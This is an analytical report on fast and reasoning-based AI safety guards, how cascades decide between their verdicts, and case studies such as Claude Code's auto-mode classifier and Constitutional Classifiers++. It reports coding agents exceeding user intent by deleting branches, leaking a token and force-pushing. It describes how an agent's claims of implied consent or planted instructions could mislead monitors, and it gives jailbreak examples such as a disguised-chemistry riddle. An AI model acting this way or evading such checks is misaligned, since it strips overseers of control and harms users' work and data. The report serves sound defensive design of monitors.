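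Na attributes the gap on images to perception rather than reasoning. When GuardReasoner-VL gives its verdict, about 6 per cent of its attention (the weight it places on each part of its input) goes to the image, compared with 47 per cent if attention were spread evenly. Both guards also read images through a component that stayed fixed during training. But a shared weakness could only explain why both guards do worse on images, not why one does worse than the other. That difference could come from the reasoning or from the guards' different base models.

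Na also found that re-sampling GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning changed 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text and 7.8 per cent on images, and that reasoning length had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). The correlation is only weak evidence that longer reasoning doesn't help, because a guard may write more about difficult cases, where it also makes more mistakes, and this could hide a real benefit.

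A verdict on an answer also has to arrive in time. A guard that needs ten seconds might judge the finished answer better than a faster one, but the user would already have read it. Na ran ResponseGuard after each sentence of an answer and stopped the answer once the guard's score reached a threshold. This interrupted 95 per cent of harmful answers before they finished, typically after 7 per cent of the text, but it also interrupted 28.5 per cent of harmless answers.

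### The case for the slow path

GuardReasoner was built on the premise that reasoning makes a guard more accurate, and it beats several guards that return only labels. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its eight-billion-parameter version had a mean F1 of 83.95, compared with 81.68 for WildGuard, an earlier guard. GuardReasoner also beat Llama Guard 3 by 12 points on prompts and 16 on answers. But Qwen3Guard, which doesn't reason, scored 84.50 at the same size under its loose mapping. The guards also learned from different data under different policies, so the rankings give little evidence about whether reasoning itself improves accuracy.

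A controlled study from NVIDIA gives better evidence. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a public moderation dataset, using reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written to support the correct labels. They also trained a dual-mode guard. Half of its training examples included reasoning, and the rest had only labels. A special token at the start of the prompt selected the mode. They tested the guards on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies supplied only at test time.

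| Training examples | Mode when tested | F1, standard benchmarks | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | no reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning | reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Half reasoning, half labels | no reasoning | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Half reasoning, half labels | reasoning | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard benchmarks, the guard that reasoned beat the guard trained on labels by 0.9 points. The dual-mode guard did just as well with its reasoning switched off, so the gain seems to come from training on written reasoning rather than from writing it for each verdict. Training on critiques also improved ThinkGuard's labels on some tests, even though it writes each critique after the label and so can't use it to choose that label. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit of reasoning in the fast path.

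On custom policies, by contrast, turning reasoning on raised the dual-mode guard's score from 0.855 to 0.868, and the guard trained on full reasoning scored higher still. One sentence of reasoning did as well as a full account on standard benchmarks but scored 2.4 points lower on custom policies.

The dual-mode guard's gain came from only one of the two custom-policy tests. On CoSA, reasoning raised the score from 0.832 to 0.865. CoSA includes policies that permit what a guard would normally flag, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film setting. On DynaGuard, which includes bans on financial and tax advice, reasoning lowered the score from 0.877 to 0.870. Reasoning may help most when a guard has to override what it learned in training, and less when it only has to recognise an additional topic. Two tests aren't enough to establish this, but SingGuard's results are broadly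 consistent with it.

### SingGuard in fast and slow mode

*SingGuard* reports scores for the same trained model in both modes. The last row gives accuracy on rules supplied at run time, and the other rows give F1.

| Test | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.9060 | 0.9119 |
| Images with text | 0.9020 | 0.9095 |
| Text prompts | 0.8740 | 0.8790 |
| Text answers | 0.8770 | 0.8696 |
| Rules supplied at run time | 0.7195 | 0.7415 |

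The slow mode was better than the fast mode by less than a point on images and text prompts, worse by about the same amount on text answers, and better by 2.2 points on run-time rules. It took 7.28 seconds per case, compared with 0.43 for the fast mode. The hybrid mode, which reasons only when the opening label has a low score, reached 0.7383 on run-time rules in an average of 0.67 seconds. It kept about 85 per cent of the slow mode's gain, so most of that gain probably came from cases where the first verdict was uncertain.

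The run-time test has 2,000 cases, split equally into four groups by the content's label under SingGuard's default policy and its correct label under the active rules.

| Default label | Correct label under the active rules | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Slow mode's net gain, of 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | 76.4% | 75.8% | −3 |
| safe | safe | 89.2% | 91.6% | +12 |
| unsafe | safe | 68.0% | 72.2% | +21 |
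| safe | unsafe | 54.2% | 57.0% | +14 |

Reasoning helped most when the active rules allowed something the default policy forbids, as in NVIDIA's CoSA result. It helped less when a new rule banned something normally acceptable, and the slow mode still missed 43 per cent of those violations. A shop that adds a ban on pesticides can't count on slow reasoning to make its guard enforce the ban reliably.

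We can also use these accuracies to estimate how often the slow verdict is right when the two modes disagree. *SingGuard* doesn't report how often they disagree, so the disagreement rates below are hypothetical. The counts come from the earlier formula for two verdicts.

| Hypothetical disagreement rate | Disagreements in 2,000 cases | Slow mode right | Fast mode right | Slow mode's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
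| 4% | 80 | 62 | 18 | 78% |
| 10% | 200 | 122 | 78 | 61% |
| 20% | 400 | 222 | 178 | 56% |

The modes must disagree on at least 2.5 per cent of the cases, because the net changes in the four groups require at least 50 changed verdicts. If they disagreed on only that many, the slow mode would be right in 94 per cent of the disagreements. An operator who knows only that the slow mode is 2.2 points more accurate can't tell whether its reversals are nearly always right or only slightly better than chance.

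Which mode is more often right also depends on the kind of content. If the modes disagreed on 10 per cent of cases in each group, the slow verdict would be right in 71 per cent of disagreements over content that the active rules newly allow, but in only 47 per cent of disagreements over content that is unsafe under both policies.

Two uncertainties affect this calculation. With 2,000 cases and a 10 per cent disagreement rate, the 95 per cent interval for the accuracy gap would run from about 0.8 to 3.6 points, so the slow mode's share could range from 54 to 68 per cent. It is also unclear whether the slow scores are based on the opening label or the final, reviewed category, because the paper's description of its scoring mentions both. Presumably they are based on the final category.

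### How stable is the difference?

Liu and colleagues' training controls for RealGuard show that the ranking can change easily. They continued training the released GuardReasoner models under matched settings, one version with written reasoning and another with labels alone.

| Size | Mean F1, labels only | Mean F1, written reasoning | Difference from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.50 | 82.04 | +0.54 |
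| 3 billion | 82.98 | 82.78 | −0.20 |
| 8 billion | 82.95 | 83.61 | +0.66 |

Reasoning scores higher at two model sizes and lower at the third, always by less than a point. Each figure comes from one representative run. When Liu and colleagues trained their full RealGuard model with three random seeds, its scores on individual tasks had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points, so a different seed could plausibly reverse any of these results.

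The averages also combine different tasks. Written reasoning was better at recognising refusals at every size, by one to two points. If we average only the scores for harmful prompts and harmful answers, the version trained on labels is slightly ahead at all three sizes, by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 points. The advantage of reasoning in this experiment therefore comes entirely from recognising refusals, which is useful but isn't what most people mean by a safety verdict.

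Both versions started from models that had already learned to reason, so the version trained on labels may have kept some of that benefit. The experiment is a fair test of whether to keep the reasoning in further training, but it doesn't measure how well a guard would do if it had never been trained on reasoning.

### What happens at strict thresholds

The studies so far mostly score each guard at its default decision rule, but many services can tolerate only a few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues tested guards under that constraint in *Reasoning's Razor*. They ran the same models with and without reasoning before the label, on nine safety datasets and six datasets for detecting false claims in AI answers. The models included general models without extra training, models built to reason, and the Llama guard described earlier, which they had trained on GuardReasoner's data.

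The table gives the trained guard's average recall on the safety data at the 1 per cent false-alarm limit discussed earlier and at three other limits.

| Harmless cases the guard may flag | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

At the default threshold, reasoning raised the guard's accuracy from 76.9 to 80.6 per cent. But with reasoning, the guard also flagged 15.3 per cent of harmless cases, far too many for most services. At every limit the researchers set on false alarms, the faster mode caught more harmful cases than reasoning did.

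Even the gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks, because training the guard to reason before answering made its immediate answers worse. The original Llama model, with no safety training, was right 80.0 per cent of the time when it answered immediately. The trained guard was only 0.6 points more accurate than that when it reasoned first.

The effect on recall comes from the scores. Without reasoning, many of the guard's scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to have moderate scores. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. This makes sense because once the guard has written that a message helps someone make a weapon, "unsafe" is almost certain to come next. The score then mostly measures how well the label fits the reasoning, rather than how likely the reasoning is to be correct.

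An invented example with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages shows how a guard can become more accurate but do worse at a strict threshold.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged at 0.5, of 1,000 | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful messages flagged at 0.5, of 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Harmful messages flagged when only 10 false alarms are allowed | 40 | 18 |

At a threshold of 0.5, reasoning is better on both harmful and harmless messages. But if all 140 messages it flags have scores close to 1, in no useful order, the operator can reduce the false alarms from 50 to 10 only by dropping four-fifths of the flagged messages, including about four-fifths of the harmful ones. Without reasoning, the false alarms mostly have lower scores than the clearest harmful messages, so a higher threshold removes a larger share of the false alarms than of those harmful messages.

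Na found a similar gap. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, LeanGuard's encoder had a recall of 44.8 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent for the reasoning guard. Na notes that rescaling the scores would not close the gap, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how a guard ranks its cases. The two guards differ in design as well as in their use of reasoning, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the controlled study by Chegini and colleagues. The similar figures in that study make it more likely that reasoning is a large part of the cause.

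The pattern also held for the eight general models that Chegini and colleagues tested without extra training. Reasoning increased safety accuracy in six and reduced it in two, but average recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate was lower with reasoning in all eight.

Telling QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 per cent certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5 to 40.1 per cent at the strict threshold, but the mode without reasoning still did better. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked no better than using the probability it assigned to the label. With reasoning, recall was 15.5 per cent using the stated number and 16.8 per cent using the probability.

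### Which verdict to expect to be right, by type of case

For plain content under a fixed policy, neither path is reliably right more often than the other. If two paths are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, so without other evidence, an operator can expect the slow path to be wrong half the time when it reverses the fast one. The two paths have nearly equal scores in Na's Llama models and in NVIDIA's dual-mode guard, although the published scores are F1 rather than accuracy.

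Reversals in one direction may still be more reliable than reversals in the other. Chegini and colleagues give a rare direct count for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless texts. When the model answered at once, it wrongly flagged 1,095 of them. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, so the reasoned verdict was right in 92 per cent of disagreements over harmless texts. This doesn't show that reasoning is more reliable overall, because a model that becomes more likely to answer "safe" will correct many false alarms and also miss more harm. The version without extra training was less accurate overall with reasoning (77.7 per cent) than when it answered at once (80.0 per cent). If the count comes from that version, the losses on harmful texts must have outweighed the gains on harmless ones.

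The slow path helps most with new rules, particularly when they contradict the policy the guard was trained on. The gain varies a great deal between models. It was small for SingGuard, but reasoning helped the untrained Qwen3-8B catch far more violations of the new shop rules described earlier. A guard that already follows new rules fairly well in its fast mode has less to gain.

Reasoning should have an even larger advantage on compositional rules, which combine several conditions. For example, a rule might ban medical advice but exempt first aid unless the user is a child. Na expects reasoning to help with such rules, and with policies that require several steps or a lookup in an outside source. This is reasonable, because a guard can write down intermediate results and use them. But none of these studies varies only the number of conditions in a rule, so we can't say how complex a rule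 has to be before the slow path is worth using.

The evidence is weaker on implicit risk, where a guard may need to infer a harmful purpose from a vague request or from an innocent caption combined with an innocent photograph. SingGuard's slow mode scored 0.75 points higher than its fast mode on images with text, and GuardReasoner-VL did better than ResponseGuard on prompts with images, though the two use different base models. The fast path did slightly better on answers in both SingGuard's and ResponseGuard's tests, perhaps because answers more often state the harm outright. I would favor the slow verdict slightly when a prompt's intent is unclear, but not when an answer can be judged from its own words.

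When a service can accept very few false alarms, the fast score is usually the better guide, even if reasoning is more accurate at the default threshold. One exception is QwQ-32B on CovidQA, which tests whether answers about COVID-19 match their source. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the model's recall was 70.6 per cent with reasoning and 26.6 per cent without it. Its reasoning mode wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of correct answers before the threshold was tightened, so there were few confident mistakes for a strict threshold to exclude.

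## Which verdict should govern

When the fast and slow paths disagree about a message, the service still has to block it or let it through, so it needs a rule fixed in advance. The rule sets which cases reach the slow path and what the slow path may change. Different rules can produce very different error rates, even with the same two guards.

### Six rules

| Rule | Cases that reach the slow path | What the slow path may do |
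|---|---|---|
| Fast path governs | any that need an explanation | explain only |
| Slow path reviews blocks | those the fast path flags | release them |
| Slow path reviews passes | those the fast path lets through | block them |
| Slow path decides everything | all | give the only verdict that counts |
| Confidence decides | those with a fast score below a threshold | change either label |
| A human decides | whichever the service chooses | advise the human |

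YuFeng-XGuard and ThinkGuard follow the first rule in normal use, and GuardReasoner follows the fourth. Of the ways to give the slow path some authority over the verdict, having it review only the messages the fast path blocks takes the least computation, because the fast path flags few messages.

Suppose the fast path has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the slow path has a recall of 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the slow path reviews only the messages that the fast path flags, the service blocks a message only when both paths flag it. Recall is then 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, and the false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent. If the slow path instead reviews only the messages that the fast path passes, the service blocks a message when either path flags it. Recall is then 1 − 0.10 ×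 0.15, or 98.5 per cent, and the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9 per cent. The table applies these rates to 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Messages the slow path judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path governs | 90% | 5% | 100 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Slow path reviews blocks | 76.5% | 0.1% | 235 | 99 | 5,850 |
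| Slow path reviews passes | 98.5% | 6.9% | 15 | 6,831 | 94,150 |
| Slow path decides everything | 85% | 2% | 150 | 1,980 | 100,000 |

The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Here, reviewing only blocks does the least harm if a miss is less than about 22 times as bad, and reviewing only passes does the least if it is more than about 36 times as bad. Between those values, it is best to let the slow path decide everything. Using the fast path alone never gives the least harm from errors, so the only reasons to do it are speed and cost. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, the two break-even points would rise to about 220 and 360, because each extra catch would come with ten times as many false alarms.

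A human could decide only the cases where the two paths disagree, but the system would then have to run both paths on every message. In this example, the human would read 6,952 messages, of which only 220 are harmful.

### What shared errors change

Real pairs of paths tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they run on the same model. In the extreme case, the slow path never flags anything that the fast path passes. Reviewing the fast path's passes then changes no verdicts, and reviewing its blocks gives the same result as letting the slow path decide everything. The middle column assumes that this holds for half of the messages and that errors on the other half are independent.

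| | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing blocks: recall | 76.5% | 80.75% | 85% |
| Reviewing blocks: false-positive rate | 0.1% | 1.05% | 2% |
| Reviewing passes: recall | 98.5% | 94.25% | 90% |
| Reviewing passes: false-positive rate | 6.9% | 5.95% | 5% |

When the two paths share more errors, reviewing block verdicts loses fewer real catches but clears fewer false alarms. Reviewing pass verdicts recovers fewer misses but adds fewer false alarms. The recalls under the two rules always add up to 175 per cent, the sum of the two paths' own recalls, so shared errors raise recall under the first rule by as much as they lower it under the second.

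A test of Alibaba's PGuard suggests how much two guards can share. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that reads the main model's internal states and scores that model's answer token by token. In a two-tier test, PGuard screened everything and sent only what it flagged to YuFeng-XGuard, which could release it. The test measured precision and recall on jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and the answers to them. The last column comes from a separate set of ordinary, harmless answers.

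| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard alone | 95.16% | 95.16% | 0.215% |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 90.77% | 95.16% | 0.144% |
| PGuard, then YuFeng-XGuard | 98.33% | 95.16% | 0.056% |

Only 0.215 per cent of ordinary answers needed review by the second guard, YuFeng-XGuard, and the review raised precision without changing recall. Recall couldn't rise because YuFeng-XGuard reviewed only the answers that PGuard had flagged. It didn't fall either, so YuFeng-XGuard released none of the harmful cases that PGuard had caught. YuFeng-XGuard's recall on its own is identical, so the two guards must have missed the same cases, and having it review PGuard's passes as well would have caught nothing more in this test. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just 62 harmful cases, three of them missed, so a larger test might well show a difference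 between the two guards.

If the two guards' errors were independent, about 0.0003 per cent of ordinary answers would have stayed blocked, but the measured rate was roughly 180 times as high. YuFeng-XGuard passes more than 99.8 per cent of harmless answers in general, but it released only about three-quarters of those PGuard had wrongly flagged. The guards use closely related lists of risk categories, which may partly explain why their errors overlap. To predict a cascade's error rates, an operator should therefore measure the slow path on the cases the fast path sends it, because its average accuracy can be misleading.

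### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of the requests, and many stopped reading them closely. Auto mode hands the decision to a classifier. Anthropic wanted the classifier to stop actions like those in its incident log, where agents had deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to alter a production database.

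In the original design, Claude Code lets many actions through without sending them to the classifier: uses of tools that can't change anything, actions that match a user's narrow permission rules, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier's first stage, which is told to "err on the side of blocking" and writes a single token, yes to block or no to allow. An action that gets a "no" runs immediately. After a "yes", the second stage receives the same input with a different instruction at the end, reasons in writing, and gives the final verdict. Since nearly all of the prompt is unchanged, the software can reuse most of the processing from the first stage.

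Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. An agent might mislead the classifier by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a web page or file might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

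Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the full pipeline.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

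The second stage released about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms, cutting them from roughly 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls. It also released about 11 per cent of the overeager actions and 4 per cent of the data leaks that the first stage had caught. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, the second stage would remove about 800 false alarms for each additional overeager action it let through. That trade is worthwhile if the action wastes an afternoon of work, but not if it destroys the only copy of a database.

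The 17 per cent is imprecise because it represents nine of only 52 actions, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic's account of the misses shows that a stage meant to find reasons for releasing an action can also accept bad ones. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

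*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates from an independent test of Claude Code on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 within it. The benchmark is hard in an unusual way because its answer key often relies on limits the user never stated, such as deleting only the user's own files. Across three coding agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs.

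When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67 to 8 per cent and its false blocks from 42 to 2 per cent. (The 67 per cent comes from a rerun of the original check, which produced three more misses than the first run.) Choosing between the two stages could not have produced that improvement, because the rule was missing from both.

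### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended using it in isolated environments. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Unattended runs and organisations with a health-privacy configuration still start in manual mode. In late October, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in most of its other Claude apps.

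The argument for the change was that auto mode does better than the human approval it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). Auto mode alone blocked 800, the testers alone blocked six, and neither blocked 110. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

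This is strong evidence against asking a human to approve every step, but weaker evidence about how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode would have blocked harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

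Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives information about whether a destination for code is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode before and after a round of such changes, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. The default classifier model has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the stage-by-stage error rates in the table describe an earlier version.

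Some rules now limit which actions the classifier may release. Anthropic distinguishes soft denials, which a user can lift by asking for the exact action, from hard denials, such as sending private data outside the organisation, which apply whatever the user asks for. But the classifier reads both as instructions in ordinary language and could misapply either. For an action that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to use a separate permission rule, which blocks the action before the classifier runs.

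The session normally continues after a block. Claude Code returns the block to the agent, which can look for a safer approach, so a false alarm often leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. An unattended run originally ended at that point, but under the current rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

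### Constitutional Classifiers++ and OpenAI's topic filter

Anthropic uses a different rule in the safeguard that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange using the internal states of the model that is writing the answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run. When its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The second score doesn't replace the first, because the system combines them:

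final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe gives 3, a probability of about 95 per cent, and the classifier gives −2, or about 12 per cent. The final score is 0.75, or about 68 per cent. If the service blocked anything above 50 per cent, it would block this exchange even though the classifier's score alone would have let it through. Only a more strongly negative classifier score would outweigh the probe's. A score of −5, for example, would lower the final score to −0.6, or about 35 per cent, and the service would allow the exchange.

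Averaging makes sense when the two components make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights using the same test data, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

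Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal, so it would have let through about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. A first stage with that many false alarms would be unusable if it could block exchanges alone. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across all the target questions). Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 per cent more computation. As in PGuard's cascade, the system still can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses.

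Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's two-stage monitoring, described in its 2025 documents, first uses a fast classifier to decide whether content is related to biology. Only related content goes to the second tier, a monitor that reasons about the risk and uses more compute. Recognising biology is easier than recognising a dangerous request, so a small model can do it with few misses. It will also forward students' homework and questions about allergies, which is acceptable if biology makes up a small share of the traffic.

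A topic filter is likely to be weakest against disguised topics. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack in which a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" stood for making hydrochloric acid. A filter that relied on chemical vocabulary could clear the riddle as harmless, and the reasoning monitor, which might have solved it, would never receive it.

### Letting confidence decide

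SingGuard's hybrid mode sends a case to the slow path when the fast path is unsure, whichever label it gave. It applies the normalised score described earlier to the opening label, *y*, and lets that label stand if the score reaches a threshold, τ:

p(y) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)) ≥ τ

If the score is below the threshold, the case goes to review and the reviewed answer replaces the label. For example, probabilities of 0.54 for "safe" and 0.36 for "unsafe" give a score of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6, so the case goes to review at a threshold of 0.9. If the guard always opens with the more probable label, the score can't fall below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 or less would send nothing to review.

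The average times for the three modes (0.43 seconds for fast, 0.67 for hybrid and 7.28 for slow) suggest that the hybrid mode sent only a small minority of cases to slow review. If a case that stops early takes as long as the fast mode and a reviewed case takes as long as the slow mode, the share was about 3.5 per cent. It could be as high as 9 per cent, because the hybrid mode can stop after giving the label, while the fast mode also names the broken rule.

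Unlike a cascade that reviews only blocked messages, this rule can catch harmful messages that the fast path would have passed, except those with a "safe" score above the threshold. Suppose the fast path misses 100 of 1,000 harmful messages and gives 40 of them a score above that threshold. Those 40 never reach the slow path, so even a perfect slow path could raise recall only from 90 to 96 per cent.

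Confident mistakes are most likely when the rules have changed since training. A guard that learned that gardening questions are harmless may be nearly certain that a question about weedkiller is safe, even on a site that has just banned pesticides. *SingGuard* acknowledges that its confidence scores may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, and its results are consistent with confident mistakes of this kind. On content that a new rule had banned, the slow mode was 2.8 points more accurate than the fast mode, and the hybrid mode was 2.1 points more accurate. On content that the active rules had newly allowed, the slow mode gained 4.2 points and the hybrid mode 3.1. The hybrid mode, which uses confidence to decide when to reason slowly, therefore lost about a quarter of the slow mode's gain in the two groups where the active rules contradicted the default policy. The gap between the slow and hybrid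 modes is only a few cases in each group of 500, so it may be partly chance.

An operator could reduce the problem by using a stricter threshold for "safe" than for "unsafe". With thresholds of 0.98 and 0.8, for example, the guard would review a "safe" verdict if its confidence was below 0.98, but an "unsafe" verdict only if its confidence was below 0.8. The guard could also review every case that involves a recently changed rule, regardless of the score. The operator could estimate how many mistakes remain by checking a random sample of confident verdicts.

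### When the slow path returns no readable verdict

A slow path can time out, refuse to discuss the content, run out of tokens, or write something that the software can't interpret as a label. The service then has to either block the case (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Keeping the first verdict fails closed when the slow path reviews cases that the fast path blocked, and fails open when it reviews cases that the fast path passed.

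The loss is easy to calculate for the earlier example, in which the slow path reviews blocks. Suppose that a random 10 per cent of reviews return no verdict.

| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every review returns a verdict | 76.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% return none, service fails closed | 77.9% | 0.59% |
| 10% return none, service fails open | 68.9% | 0.09% |

Failing open, or releasing a message when its review is unreadable, loses almost eight points of recall and prevents hardly any false alarms. Failures are also unlikely to be random in practice. A model is more likely to refuse when the content looks dangerous, and an attacker who learned of this rule could write messages designed to make the review unreadable.

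Claude Code blocks an action if another safety system refuses the classifier's request to check it, or if the software can't read the classifier's response. It leaves these blocks off its list of denied actions and shows a message that the check "had no usable answer", so the user can tell a failed check from a judgement that the action was unsafe. A refused check doesn't count towards the three or 20 blocks that return control to the user. More generally, Anthropic says Claude Code retries temporary failures, such as an overloaded server, up to ten times before it shows an error.

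The rule is different for work that is already finished. When a subagent (a helper that the main agent started) completes its task, the classifier reviews its actions before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, since withholding it wouldn't undo anything the subagent had done. The report comes with a note to verify the work.

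Failing closed, which means blocking an action when the checker gives no verdict, can make a broken checker look safe. Yang and colleagues re-sent Claude Code's recorded checks to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 out-of-scope actions to one, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Someone who looked only at the misses would have concluded that the stronger model was the better judge. Operators should therefore count missing verdicts separately and trigger an alarm when they become common.

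A sensible procedure is to retry the check once in a simpler format, such as asking for the label alone. If that fails too, the service can block anything severe or irreversible and tell the user that the check failed. For minor, reversible cases, it can use the fast verdict.

### What to hold and what to let through

Reviewing blocks has an advantage that error rates don't measure, because a service can keep a message blocked while the slow path runs. If the review clears the message, the user has lost only the time it took. In chat, the service can pause an answer as soon as the fast path flags it. Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86 per cent within the first tenth of their text, so pausing at that point would keep most of the answer from the user. Only flagged messages have to wait, so the average added delay is small.

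Holding everything the fast check passes for review would delay almost everyone. Reviewing it afterwards avoids the delay, but works only if the service can undo the result. A social network can remove a post an hour later, although some people will have read it. A chatbot can't take back instructions that the user has already copied, and a coding agent can't restore a deleted database that has no backup. For irreversible actions that could do severe harm, the delay is usually worth it, and a flag from either the fast check or the slower explanation should stop the action until a human has reviewed it.

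A service can use different rules for different kinds of content. It could let the slow path overturn blocks for insults, where false alarms are common and a miss does limited harm, but require both paths to clear anything about building weapons. Claude Code already varies its checks according to what the user can undo, and lets edits inside a project run without a classifier check.

The choice of rule also affects accountability for decisions. When the fast path governs, the written explanation comes from a step that could not change the outcome. When the slow path reviews blocks, a block stands only because the slow path did not release it. The slow path's explanation may still be unfaithful, but the decision depended on the step that produced it. That gives a platform with a legal duty to state its reasons a better starting point. The drawback is that there is no explanation for the messages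 the fast path passed, including the harmful ones.

Confidence routing and combined scores make this harder. In SingGuard's hybrid mode, a confident block comes with no reasoning. If the service generates an explanation later, it should tell the reader that the explanation played no part in the decision. In Constitutional Classifiers++, a high score from one component can put an exchange over the limit even when the other component rates it harmless, so an explanation based on only one component would be incomplete. Claude Code usually gives only the name of the matched rule, such as data exfiltration. This is less informative than a paragraph of reasons, but less likely to mislead the user with reasons that played no part in the classifier's decision.

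Whatever the rule, the operator should record both labels, the fast score, whether either verdict was missing, and which path's verdict took effect. Otherwise, when someone complains that a message was wrongly blocked, the operator can't tell whether the fast path was too strict, the slow path failed to correct it, or the review never ran.

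## Disagreement as a signal for human oversight

Whichever verdict takes effect, an operator can treat the disagreement as a reason to have a person review the case. Machine-learning researchers have used disagreement between models in this way since the early 1990s, at first to decide which examples to pay someone to label.

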